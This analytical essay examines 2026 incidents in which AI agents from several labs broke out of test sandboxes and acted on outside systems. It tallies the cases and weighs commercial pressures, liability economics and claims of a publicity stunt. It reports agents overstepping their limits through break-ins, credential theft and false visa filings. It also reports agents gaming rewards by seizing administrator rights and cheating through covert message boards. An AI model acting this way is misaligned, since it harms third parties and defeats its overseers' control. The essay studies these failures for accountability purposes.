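At least one of Anthropic's cases involved no break-in. On 9 October the company described some of its agents' activity on outside websites without naming the sites. The New York Times then reported, citing two people with knowledge of the incidents, that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them. The harm was trivial, but the agents had made false submissions to a government, and a more capable agent might have completed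 the forms.

### More than 100 warnings

In early October, news organisations reported that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026). The number comes from OpenAI's running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It is an accurate count of warnings, but not of hacked organisations, because, as TechSpot explains, OpenAI also sends a notice when it cannot tell whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public.

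The warnings cover cases of varying severity. In the most serious, an agent may have got past security controls or made a service less available to others, and OpenAI says it notifies the owners of these services first. The least serious involve what the company calls "agent spam", where agents post material on other people's sites that someone then has to clean up.

The figure of more than 100 notices is also weak evidence of how fast the problem was growing. It covers notices sent up to 26 September, but *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news summary from that same day, reports "dozens". The total may have risen sharply in a last batch, or "dozens" may have been loose wording. Either way, the number of notices depends on how far OpenAI has got with its review, and many of the incidents were months old.

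That review covers roughly 50 petabytes of records, or 50 million gigabytes. It uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's advanced AI chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems flag possible cases, and people then examine the evidence. OpenAI expects to notify more organisations, although it has found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

The review also found harm to people other than website owners. OpenAI found that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. Agents had also posted users' images on hosting sites, and OpenAI has been removing them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports that agents also interacted with several US government sites in unexpected ways.

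### Who noticed, and how late

The table compares the main cases other than the attack on Hugging Face. All dates are in 2026.

| Lab and service affected | Attack | Disclosure | Why the agents were online | Harm | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | April or later | 30 July | Contractor test, connected by mistake | Credentials and data taken, records deleted, malware run on 15 systems | Anthropic, in a log review |
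| Anthropic: outside systems, fourth incident | January | After August | Contractor test, connected by mistake | Break-in | Anthropic, after its first review missed it |
| OpenAI: a real website | By 29 July | 4 August | Contractor test, connected by mistake | Break-in, site's credentials used | Irregular |
| Meta: one company | Before August 5 | 5 August | Contractor test, connected by mistake | Break-in | Unclear; the press reported it first |
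| Google: three companies | May | 18 September | Contractor test | Break-ins | Unclear; Google knew by July |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models under test at AISI: GitHub users and others | 25–28 July | 4 August | Hacking test, connected on purpose | Deception and attempted attacks; AISI found no real-world harm | AISI's security team |
| OpenAI: DseWiki | From May, for about two months | 4 September | Web research | More than 15,000 unwanted edits | The wiki's moderators, then outside researchers |
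| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | September | Agents on the open web | Attack on a software registry | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI: Wikimedia | From 12 May | Early October | Probably web research | Unwanted edits, heavy traffic, failed attacks | Wikimedia Foundation |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | September | Web research | Access controls bypassed | Apparently OpenAI, in its log review |
| Anthropic: US State Department | Before October | 9 October | Agents on the open web | 20 incomplete visa applications | Anthropic; the press identified the site |

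Many of these agents had no instructions to hack anything. One was looking up medicine spending when it bypassed the restrictions on a government portal. Labs can fairly argue that a model in a capture-the-flag exercise has been instructed to attack, so it is still more or less following instructions if it reaches a real system by mistake, but that argument does not apply to the agent looking up medicine spending. Better isolation of hacking tests would have prevented the Irregular and AISI cases, but not the DseWiki or Medicare cases, because those agents needed the web to do their work.

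Several of OpenAI's cases also began at about the same time. The message board in its package store dates from 8–12 May, the test edits linked to DseWiki began on 11 May, and the edits on Wikipedia began on 12 May. The attack on RubyGems was also in May. Only the agents on the wikis were allowed online, but they and the agents using the package store both built message boards and used them to cheat. A single model in training could explain this, as could a change in how OpenAI rewarded its models, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish either.

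AISI, which is not a lab, is the only tester in the table known to have caught its agents while they were still at work. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old logs, and it began searching only because OpenAI had made an announcement. Outside researchers brought the DseWiki and RubyGems cases to public attention, and the Wikimedia Foundation found the activity on its sites itself. These discoveries were possible partly because wikis keep a public history of every edit. When an agent quietly copies a company's database, outsiders have no such record to examine, and the two victims that Anthropic reached in July did not know that anything had happened.

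The known cases are therefore a minimum and don't allow a fair ranking of the labs. OpenAI has by far the most, but it is also searching an enormous archive, and researchers have searched public websites specifically for its agents. Meta and Google appear in the table only through tests run by a contractor that was already under scrutiny. Their agents may have behaved better on the open web, or nobody may have looked as hard for incidents.

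## What commercial pressures make a lab accept the risk?

Several conditions that made the attacks of 2026 possible also helped the labs' business. Customers want agents that keep working when a task gets difficult. Tasks on the live web cost a lab little, and loosely isolated sandboxes let researchers work faster. A company can come to accept a risk through many small decisions that each save some money or time, so these benefits don't show that anyone at a lab weighed a break-in against revenue.

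### Persistence and hacking skill

An agent that stops at the first obstacle saves its user little work, so labs have a commercial reason to train for persistence. OpenAI says models that can work for long periods are crucial for complex tasks. It trained the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face to be persistent and to work well with other agents. In the hacking tests, the same persistence led its agents towards forbidden methods.

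Reinforcement learning makes it hard to train persistent agents that don't break rules. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make the site show a particular time for the post's last update. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent searched its surroundings and found that its browser had administrator rights. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time, and the grader rewarded it. Some customers would call this resourceful if they didn't know the agent had taken control of their computer. OpenAI acknowledges that it sometimes wants agents to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones in training.

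The agents' cooperation seems to have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its frontier models to divide up work and exchange information through an official tool, because a team of agents finishes sooner than a single agent. It believes this training led to the unofficial message boards. Agents had learned that cooperation helps, and some found other ways to cooperate when the tool was switched off.

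The connection with sales is indirect, because OpenAI never planned to sell the research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which it does sell, took part in the attack with its filters off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a third model, from the same family as Astra, was involved in the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI points out that this model's later training differed from Astra's. The episode is therefore weak evidence about Astra, but it suggests that the behaviour was not limited to one failed prototype.

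There is also a market for models that can hack, because security teams want to find the flaws in their systems before criminals do. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, it invited defenders to apply for its trusted access programme, which lets approved teams use its models for security work. It had already admitted Hugging Face to the programme. A lab that wants to serve these customers needs models that are good at hacking and difficult tests to measure how good they are.

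A lab's safeguards can drive away some of these customers. Hugging Face turned to an open model during the attack because commercial models refused to analyse its logs. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* warns that competition could drive labs to weaken the safeguards on the models they sell. The attacks of 2026 don't support this forecast, because testers had switched the filters off to measure ability, not to please customers.

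### Training tasks from the web and from vendors

Reinforcement learning requires huge numbers of tasks. To teach an agent to do research online, a lab can build imitation websites, fill them with believable content and maintain them, or it can send the agent to the real web, which already exists, changes every day and is where customers will use the product. Using the real web is cheaper for the lab partly because other people pay for the servers and clean up after the agents, as the Wikimedia Foundation had to.

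OpenAI's sandboxes were a compromise between these options. According to its technical report, the controls "balanced security and utility" given the company's understanding of the threat at the time. Some tasks required web pages or software packages, so the rules were stricter for some tasks than others. For some tasks, OpenAI ran a service that fetched web content under central controls. In May, agents used this service to create the relay on Hugging Face's platform, so even an approved and supervised connection let them act on someone else's site.

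Simulations have problems too. The social media site that couldn't set the time was a simulation, and the agent learned to take over its machine from that faulty task. OpenAI says it tries to repair such tasks, but its training runs are too large to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. More careful checking would catch more of the faults, but it would take more staff and computing time.

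Labs buy some of their training tasks from vendors, usually as "environments", which combine a task, a simulated computer and a grader. Buyers want tasks that current models fail, because a model learns little from what it can already do. But models also fail impossible tasks, so a broken environment can look like a hard one unless someone at the lab works through the task by hand. A vendor who spends money on checking may lose the order to one who doesn't.

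Utah Teapot, a pseudonymous commentator on the data industry, made much the same complaint in late summer 2026, describing environments full of bugs. The commentator argued that the labs were partly to blame because their requests and purchases encouraged the faults. This account relies on unnamed contacts at vendors and doesn't connect any purchased task to a particular attack.

Anthropic's figures show that faulty tasks are common. In April 2026, the company froze changes for about a month to the environments it used to train its main models. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put the flagged ones back only after repairing them. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a version of its Opus model on 80 environments that it knew a model could cheat in. That model cheated 37% of the time in one comparison, and 97% of the time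 when the task was impossible. A lab that buys tasks in bulk without checking them may therefore be paying for tasks that teach its models to cheat and give them opportunities to do it.

Anthropic took stronger action after its break-ins came to light. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company announced on 1 September that it had paused for several weeks the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments it used to train unreleased models. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

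Utah Teapot reported that the pause had also affected vendors. Industry contacts said that Anthropic had stopped some purchases because the products were poor, not because it needed fewer tasks, and that it was expanding the team that checks outside data. If this is right, it matters more than the temporary pause in training, because a large customer that refuses broken tasks gives every vendor a reason to test its tasks. It would also mean that Anthropic could have insisted on better quality before the incidents.

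### Research speed against containment

Labs rarely say publicly that security slows them down, but OpenAI did so twice within about two weeks. On 21 July it announced strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity". Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the Black Hat conference on 5 August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". By the end of August OpenAI had also delayed reinforcement learning for its frontier models and assigned much more computing power to monitoring.

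The details make these statements believable, even though a company in trouble has an interest in advertising its sacrifices. OpenAI at first cut its research sandboxes off from all outside networks, and it removed Artifactory from them entirely. Under the new rules, high-risk work has no internet access beyond a store of saved pages, and other researchers need case-by-case approval to fetch live ones. When a monitor raises a serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

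Each of these rules will sometimes stop a harmless experiment, which explains why a research team might resist them as long as nothing has gone wrong. This may also help explain why OpenAI let a run continue after the alert of 27 June, though the company hasn't given its reasons. According to Axios, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem when it resumed its tests on 7 July.

Labs sometimes choose the slower course without a scandal to force them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it noticed signs of reward hacking. From April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. It made both decisions months before it disclosed any break-in, which suggests that labs don't always put growth first. Yet in the same months, Anthropic was running hacking tests with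 Irregular on machines that it wrongly believed were offline. Although it was willing to fund large security projects, it failed to make the simple check of whether those machines were connected to the internet.

### The fear of slowing down alone

A delay hurts a lab more if its rivals keep going. Customers can switch to a newer model within days, and a lab that falls behind may also find it harder to attract researchers and investors. Some labs also make the moral argument that if the most careful company slows down, a less careful one will take the lead.

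Anthropic used this argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its precautions to its models' abilities. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause even if other labs didn't. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, it "could result in a world that is less safe".

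GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, describes a further reason for the change. Under the old policy, a model that reached a higher danger threshold would have triggered very expensive precautions or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the threshold, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk. This argument is unusually frank for a lab, since Anthropic is conceding that the cost of precautions can distort its judgement of danger. Anthropic concluded that the rule should be less costly, but it could equally have concluded that someone without a stake in the answer should decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

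Labs can reasonably fear less careful rivals, but this fear is a poor guide to action because every lab can apply it to the others. If each lab thinks it is the responsible one, none slows down, even if all would prefer a slower pace.

Events in August showed how hard it is for labs to reassure one another. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might make a pause necessary. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents. The two pauses may well have overlapped, but OpenAI could not have taken Anthropic's into account if it didn't know about it. A lab that slows down without announcing it loses just as much time and gives its rivals no reason to slow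 down too.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a related criticism in Fortune (2026). He welcomed the pauses as a first step but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Leaders and employees at several labs have called for such coordination in a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier. Axios noted at the time that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping.

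### Who pays when a model breaks in

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose decision caused it. Factory smoke is the usual example. If the neighbours bear the damage, the factory owner will buy fewer filters than the neighbours' health would justify, even without meaning them any harm.

California makes this argument about AI in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* objects that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Hugging Face, for example, had to replace the credentials for all its infrastructure, including parts the agents had not entered, and wipe and rebuild one of its core groups of servers, according to the company's account, quoted by thezvi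 in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*.

This example, with invented figures, shows how such costs can affect a lab's decisions. Suppose a lab is about to run a series of hacking tests, and there is a 10% chance that its agents will escape and cause a loss of $500 million. Better isolation and a live monitor would cost $20 million and reduce the chance to 1%. These precautions would cut the expected loss from $50 million to $5 million. Subtracting their cost from the $45 million saved leaves society $25 million better off in expectation.

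The precaution may not be worth its cost to the lab if outsiders bear most of the loss. Suppose the lab would bear only a fifth of the loss, through compensation, lost customers and its own repairs. The precaution would then save the lab $9 million but cost it $20 million, so a lab that looks only at its own accounts will skip it. The lab would need to bear more than 44% of the loss ($20 million divided by $45 million) before the precaution was worth buying.

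The lab's share also matters less if nobody traces the attack back to it. To keep the example simple, assume that a lab that isn't caught pays nothing. It will then buy the precaution only if

share of the loss it bears × chance of being caught × $45 million > $20 million.

The table shows the lab's expected saving for different combinations.

| Share of the loss the lab bears if caught | Always caught | Caught half the time | Caught a quarter of the time |
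|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $9.0 million: skips it | $4.5 million: skips it | $2.3 million: skips it |
| 50% | $22.5 million: buys it | $11.3 million: skips it | $5.6 million: skips it |
| 80% | $36.0 million: buys it | $18.0 million: skips it | $9.0 million: skips it |
| 100% | $45.0 million: buys it | $22.5 million: buys it | $11.3 million: skips it |

A lab that is caught only a quarter of the time skips the precaution even if it then has to compensate everyone in full. The precaution would make financial sense only if the lab had to pay at least about $890 million for a $500 million loss. This is the economic case for adding penalties to compensation when offences are hard to detect. The alternative is to make detection more likely, for instance by requiring labs to keep logs and let outsiders inspect them.

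A lab also partly controls its chance of being caught. A monitor makes an attack less likely, but if one happens anyway, the monitor leaves a record that the lab knew about it. A lab that expects to pay only for what others can prove therefore has a reason not to monitor too closely. Anthropic's old thresholds had a similar problem, because an honest finding would have been expensive for the company that made it.

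Competition widens the gap between the lab's interests and everyone else's. Suppose the precaution also delays a product, and the lab loses $30 million in profit to a rival. The precaution now costs the lab $50 million in total, so the lab will skip it even if it were certain to be caught and had to bear the entire loss. For society, most of that $30 million has only moved from one company to another, so the precaution is still worth having. If all labs had to take the same precaution at the same time, they would lose fewer customers to one another, and the precaution would cost each of them less. This is the best economic argument for the coordination that Adler and the letter's signatories want.

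The example assumes that the lab could pay for the damage, but a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, it would bear at most a tenth of it, whatever a court ordered. The incentive to take precautions is therefore weakest for the worst outcomes.

### Did anyone actually make this calculation?

The example shows what a lab would do if it cared only about money and understood the risks. Real labs may not fit either assumption, and several facts about the 2026 attacks are hard to explain as the result of calculated choices.

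OpenAI has borne considerable losses. It locked away the research model and its relatives, delayed other training and rebuilt much of its research infrastructure. It also has to win back the trust of customers who might give its agents access to their own systems. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make the company give up any profits from the practices the state objects to. Such an order would take away what a lab gained by skipping a precaution, on top of whatever it owed for the harm. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what share of the total loss it will bear, but the share could be well above the fifth in the example.

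The agents also took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A company indifferent only to outsiders would still have protected its own systems, because it would suffer nearly all the harm from a break-in there.

OpenAI also left out precautions that would have cost very little. After the incident, it repeated its hacking tests with the standard instructions and software that surround its coding product, Codex. In these preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. Perhaps the testers had worried that such instructions would lower the scores they were trying to measure. But a few paragraphs of instructions cost almost nothing, and even a lab that bears only a fifth of the loss in the example would pay up to $9 million for the precaution there. A lab may refuse an expensive safeguard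 because outsiders bear most of the loss, but that doesn't explain why it would overlook one that is nearly free.

thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks incompetence is the better explanation. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both left models with lowered safeguards unsupervised, and that neither first had its models try their best to escape from the sandbox. In his view they made "the same dumb mistake" and are still among the more responsible companies in the field.

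AISI's experience supports him. The institute is a government body with no commercial rivals or models to sell, yet it put agents on the open internet without anyone watching them live. Commercial pressure can't have been necessary for this kind of failure. But AISI did share one incentive with the labs, because most of the harm from its tests would also have fallen on outsiders.

Commercial pressure can also contribute to incompetence, because a company tends to become good at what it rewards. OpenAI protected its products with filters, careful instructions and a second model that reviewed risky actions. It had monitored agents' reasoning mainly in internal coding and much less in research. The safeguards were strongest where a failure would have hurt paying customers or the company's own code. We would expect this pattern if the externality argument is right. But OpenAI may simply have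 believed that research agents needed less supervision because they were in a sandbox, in which case the pattern came from an honest mistake about how well the sandbox worked.

In a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". The complaint, filed on 16 November, describes the attack on Hugging Face as the predictable result of an internal culture with those priorities. It also states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

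The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that it believes but has yet to prove. The figure of 80 shows that the problem was widespread, but it is weak evidence of motive unless OpenAI knew of the incidents at the time, and the company discovered many of its agents' actions only in later reviews. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it does little to rebut the charge, because a race between labs would lead all of them to skip the same precautions.

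Only internal records could settle the question, and outsiders have seen very few. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour and had no mandate to examine management decisions. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

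The most useful records would be the messages about the decisions to let the flagged run continue on 27 June and to restart the tests ten days later. If someone mentioned the danger to outside systems and then argued that waiting would delay a result, that would be strong evidence of a deliberate trade-off. An estimate of what an incident might cost the company would be strong evidence too.

If a lab acted under commercial pressure without making such a calculation, the evidence would be different. It might show that engineers asked for better isolation or for monitoring of research work, and that managers refused because of a deadline or a shortage of computing power, without discussing who could get hurt. Staff targets that rewarded finished runs but not prevented incidents would also suggest this, as would contracts that paid task vendors for quantity and allowed few rejections.

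If incompetence is the main explanation, the records should instead show that the on-call staff never passed the alert on, that nobody had proposed the missing controls, and that the people who restarted the tests believed their repairs had solved the problem. OpenAI's account of the restart fits this explanation, and so does its statement that the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand the message board, but both come from the company under suspicion. If staff also let runs continue after similar warnings when no launch or test result was due, deadlines probably had little to do with the decision in June.

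## Could a lab gain from the publicity?

Within days of OpenAI's 21 July announcement, some people online dismissed the attack on Hugging Face as a marketing stunt. That could mean that OpenAI staged the attack, that it announced a real attack in a way that advertised its models, or that it took less care with its tests because it expected a model with frightening hacking skills to win it attention. An argument against one of these accusations may not answer the others.

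OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic made all three easier to believe. Anthropic's Mythos drew a great deal of attention in April 2026 for its hacking ability, and OpenAI introduced its own cybersecurity model that month, as Nolan noted in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it’s starting to turn violent* (2026). Some security analysts were tired of such stories well before July. When the Associated Press reported in June that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, one of them joked that the model would first have to drive to the National Security Agency's headquarters and find parking. Straight Arrow's account of the July dispute, *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, includes the joke.

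### Did OpenAI stage the attack?

Nobody has publicly produced an order, a message or a witness to show that OpenAI staged the attack. The case that it did rests on a motive and a reasonable distrust of the sources. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack*, an early commentary, pointed out that all the information came from "invested and biased sources" and that the story "makes that company look awesome", but the alternative it suggested was a badly configured setting rather than a plot.

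Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also reacted unusually for a victim. He thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", according to the law professor Kate Klonick (2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*).

Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called the stunt theory "ridiculous" in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He argued that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked one of its partners, that the company had failed to notice for several days, and that law enforcement was involved. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought people believed the theory too easily because it sounded cynical. In his view, a company clearly can't attract customers by admitting that its product sometimes escapes its control and commits serious crimes.

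Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, quotes Miles and another commenter, jd_pressman. If the incident was a stunt, jd_pressman argued, either Hugging Face was in on it and lied to the police, or OpenAI thought it good for business to give another company grounds for legal action over a felony.

The police report is strong evidence against a joint stunt, because Hugging Face contacted law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists before it knew whose agents had broken in. The case against a stunt by OpenAI alone is weaker. OpenAI could have gambled that a friendly partner would forgive it, and Delangue was gracious. But it would also have needed prosecutors, regulators and every other affected company to be as forgiving.

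A staged attack should also have left traces in how the tests were set up and how OpenAI behaved afterwards.

| If OpenAI had staged the attack | What happened |
|---|---|
| The task would have steered agents towards Hugging Face | The instructions told each agent to use only the flaw it was given |
| Staff would have followed the attack and ended it when they had enough to show | Hugging Face cut off the last agents, and OpenAI made the connection a week later |
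| OpenAI would have chosen when the story came out | Hugging Face published first, five days before OpenAI |
| The attacker would have been a model that customers could soon buy | About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell |

Someone who thinks the attack was a stunt could argue that OpenAI only pretended not to know about it, but the agents' behaviour suggests that nobody at OpenAI had good control of them. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but the rest carried on at Hugging Face for another day and a half, and agents later took over part of OpenAI's own research network. Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped at once, which gives the stunt theory some support.

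The scale of OpenAI's testing is a more ordinary explanation for its failure to notice. The software developer Martin Alderson, who asked in the title of a post whether this was "a very bad marketing stunt", suggested that OpenAI was probably running a huge number of tests at once, perhaps on several versions of the same model. Willison (2026) wrote in *The first known runaway AI agent* that the mistakes were easier to imagine at that scale. The later inquiry supports Alderson's suggestion, since it found that the round of tests involved tens of thousands of agents.

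In a subtler form of the theory, a manager gave no order but left the sandbox weak, hoping something spectacular would happen. The agents' transcripts can't rule this out, because they would look the same whether or not the weakness was deliberate. Hugging Face was also a fairly predictable target. According to OpenAI, an agent looking for a missing file on 13 May had searched the site and tried to get the file with an exposed login. Still, the manager would have had to count on the agents finding several unknown flaws in other companies' software and choosing a victim that would react kindly.

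What happened to OpenAI afterwards also counts against staging. OpenAI paused training after the attack, and Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that a company wouldn't invent an incident that forced it to do that. He promised to "eat crow" if OpenAI had needed to rearrange its computers anyway. On 26 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI could have staged the attack and misjudged the consequences, but the stunt would have had to go wrong in a great many ways. There is no evidence that anyone staged the attack, and most of what is known about it would be hard to explain if someone had.

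### Did the announcement advertise the models?

Most of the professional critics never claimed that OpenAI had staged anything. Klonick explicitly rejects the idea. She complains that "the apology doubles as an advertisement" because OpenAI described a real failure in a way that made its product look impressive.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have drafted his press release, not his marketing team. He told Straight Arrow that the post was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". In his view, the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in reducing its models' guardrails, running them in poorly sealed environments and not watching them closely enough to shut them down.

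If these critics are right, we should expect the announcement to give more space to the models' skill than to the company's mistakes, offer readers something to sign up for, and leave out facts that make OpenAI look careless.

The post is titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the word "partner" because Hugging Face had caught someone exploiting its systems, and the culprit turned out to be OpenAI. She called the post "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed how serious the matter was (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

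The body of the post describes an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It includes a chart from the UK's AISI in which an OpenAI model ranks first. It invites other defenders to apply for OpenAI's trusted access programme and announces that Hugging Face has joined, which Klonick calls a "sales funnel". It ends with warm words from Delangue.

The original text's omissions are just as informative. It gives no dates for the attack or its discovery, so a reader could not have worked out that the attack went unnoticed for more than a week. It calls the test environment "highly isolated", although agents had already escaped OpenAI's sandboxes in May and taken over its package store in June. It also contains no apology, although Hugging Face, the victim, had apologized to its users five days earlier.

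OpenAI also described the main attacker as an "even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like an upcoming product. Alexander guessed that it was GPT-6, then corrected himself when OpenAI clarified the point a week later. If a well-informed reader took the announcement as a preview of the next release, many customers and investors probably did too.

The post has a fair defence. OpenAI published it a day after making the connection with Hugging Face, and called its findings preliminary. It admitted that the filters had been off and that its monitoring during internal tests needed to improve. It also had good reason to discuss the models' skill, because a security team deciding how urgently to fix its systems needs to know what attackers can now do. The agents had found and combined unknown flaws at two companies, so a more modest description might have been less accurate.

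That defence explains the phrase "state-of-the-art", but not the talk of partnership or the missing dates. OpenAI had time to include the dates, since it included a chart and a quotation from its victim's chief executive. Its post of 26 August shows that it could write differently. In that post, OpenAI says that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to it. But by then it had had five more weeks to investigate and had read its critics.

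Other critics worried more about who gets the blame. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow that the idea of a model "going rogue" lets a company blame the model instead of its own experiment. Fortune (2026) makes the same point and quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks such language makes the already hard problem of controlling AI harder.

In its account of the attack, OpenAI attributes nearly every action to the models, which identify, exploit, infer and search. It gives much less attention to the staff who switched off the filters and connected the sandbox to the package store. Journalists largely kept this emphasis. CNBC wrote in its headline that the models broke out of their environment, and ABC7 reported that the technology had "acted on its own". OpenAI did not use the word "rogue" in its announcement, however, so the company is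 not solely to blame for that description.

Hugging Face had its own reasons to like the story. It hosts openly available models, and its best argument for them was that a Chinese open model had helped when the commercial ones refused. Alexander points out that Delangue shared posts crediting this model with a "heroic stand" when it had only analysed the records of the attack afterwards. Delangue also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. At the same time, he asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack, so their interests didn't always coincide. But his praise is weak evidence that OpenAI had behaved well. Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the cloud storage company Box, said of the announcement that "both companies look great".

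Newton replies to this milder accusation that any benefit to OpenAI could hardly outweigh the risk of a model that can't be controlled. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the accusation. By 21 July the attack had already happened, so OpenAI could choose only how to describe it, and a flattering description would reduce the damage whether or not the whole affair left the company worse off.

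The announcement did advertise OpenAI's models. Hutchins makes the stronger claim that OpenAI put publicity first and the admission second. The text can't prove the company's priorities, but it contains a good deal of support for his claim.

### Did the hope of attention make OpenAI careless?

The remaining accusation is the hardest to test, because it could be true even if nobody wanted an attack. If managers at a lab have watched a rival get weeks of coverage for a model that hacks, they will want high scores on difficult hacking tests, and they may worry less about an escape if they think even that would impress people. Hutchins suspected this attitude when he said that OpenAI seemed to believe "any publicity is good publicity", though he was talking about the announcement, not the tests.

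The record doesn't show that precautions were weakest in the tests most likely to make news, as we would expect if this attitude explained the lax precautions. OpenAI's agents built their first message board during routine training tasks, which nobody outside the company would have heard about if they had gone well. AISI, which has no models to sell, also left its agents unwatched.

A lab that welcomed this sort of attention would probably have announced its other break-ins quickly. Google knew by July that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, but didn't confirm it until September. OpenAI took about as long to tell the Australian authorities about the Medicare portal. Both companies acted as if the news were embarrassing. OpenAI was quicker to disclose the attack on Hugging Face, but it had little choice, because Hugging Face had already gone public and had found the name of OpenAI's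 server in its investigation.

Showing off a model's hacking skill can also harm a lab. Newton reports that safety experts thought the attack put OpenAI's models at the "Critical" level of the company's own rulebook, which could mean halting further development. Beth Barnes of METR argues that OpenAI deserves credit for testing models with their refusals reduced. It could have skipped such tests, reported finding no worrying abilities and avoided the risk. If she is right, running the tests is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted publicity, although that doesn't excuse the way it ran them.

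The prospect of publicity could still have played some part. It might have affected which tests managers considered urgent, or how much delay they would accept for security, without anyone writing it down. An email about announcing the ExploitGym scores, sent while engineers were asking for more time to repair the sandbox, would be good evidence of this. No such email is public, and the ordinary pressures of cost and speed, together with incompetence, explain the known facts well enough.

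### When danger is a selling point

When a model breaks into a well-defended company, buyers learn that it is good at breaking into companies, and some of them want that skill for their own defence. With most other products, an accident drives buyers away because it shows that the product is bad, as when a car's brakes fail. In its announcement, OpenAI cited AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and then wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". A test in a sealed sandbox could not have shown this as convincingly.

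Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared the case to a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He told Combs that we would demand accountability rather than marvel at the chemistry. He is right about the neighbours, but a factory that needed a stronger solvent might well want to buy the product. Publicity about an AI attack might likewise attract customers who want a more capable model.

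There is little evidence that OpenAI gained from the publicity. An opinion piece by Startbase, a website about start-ups, cites a count of media mentions by the analysts Coleo. In that count, Claude appeared more often than OpenAI's models in German and international media until the attack, after which OpenAI overtook Anthropic. The count does not separate blame from praise, and OpenAI had also released new models that summer, which may have contributed. Nobody seems to have published sales or investment figures that isolate the effect of the attack. Klonick has only predicted that the story could help OpenAI sell shares to the public for the first time.

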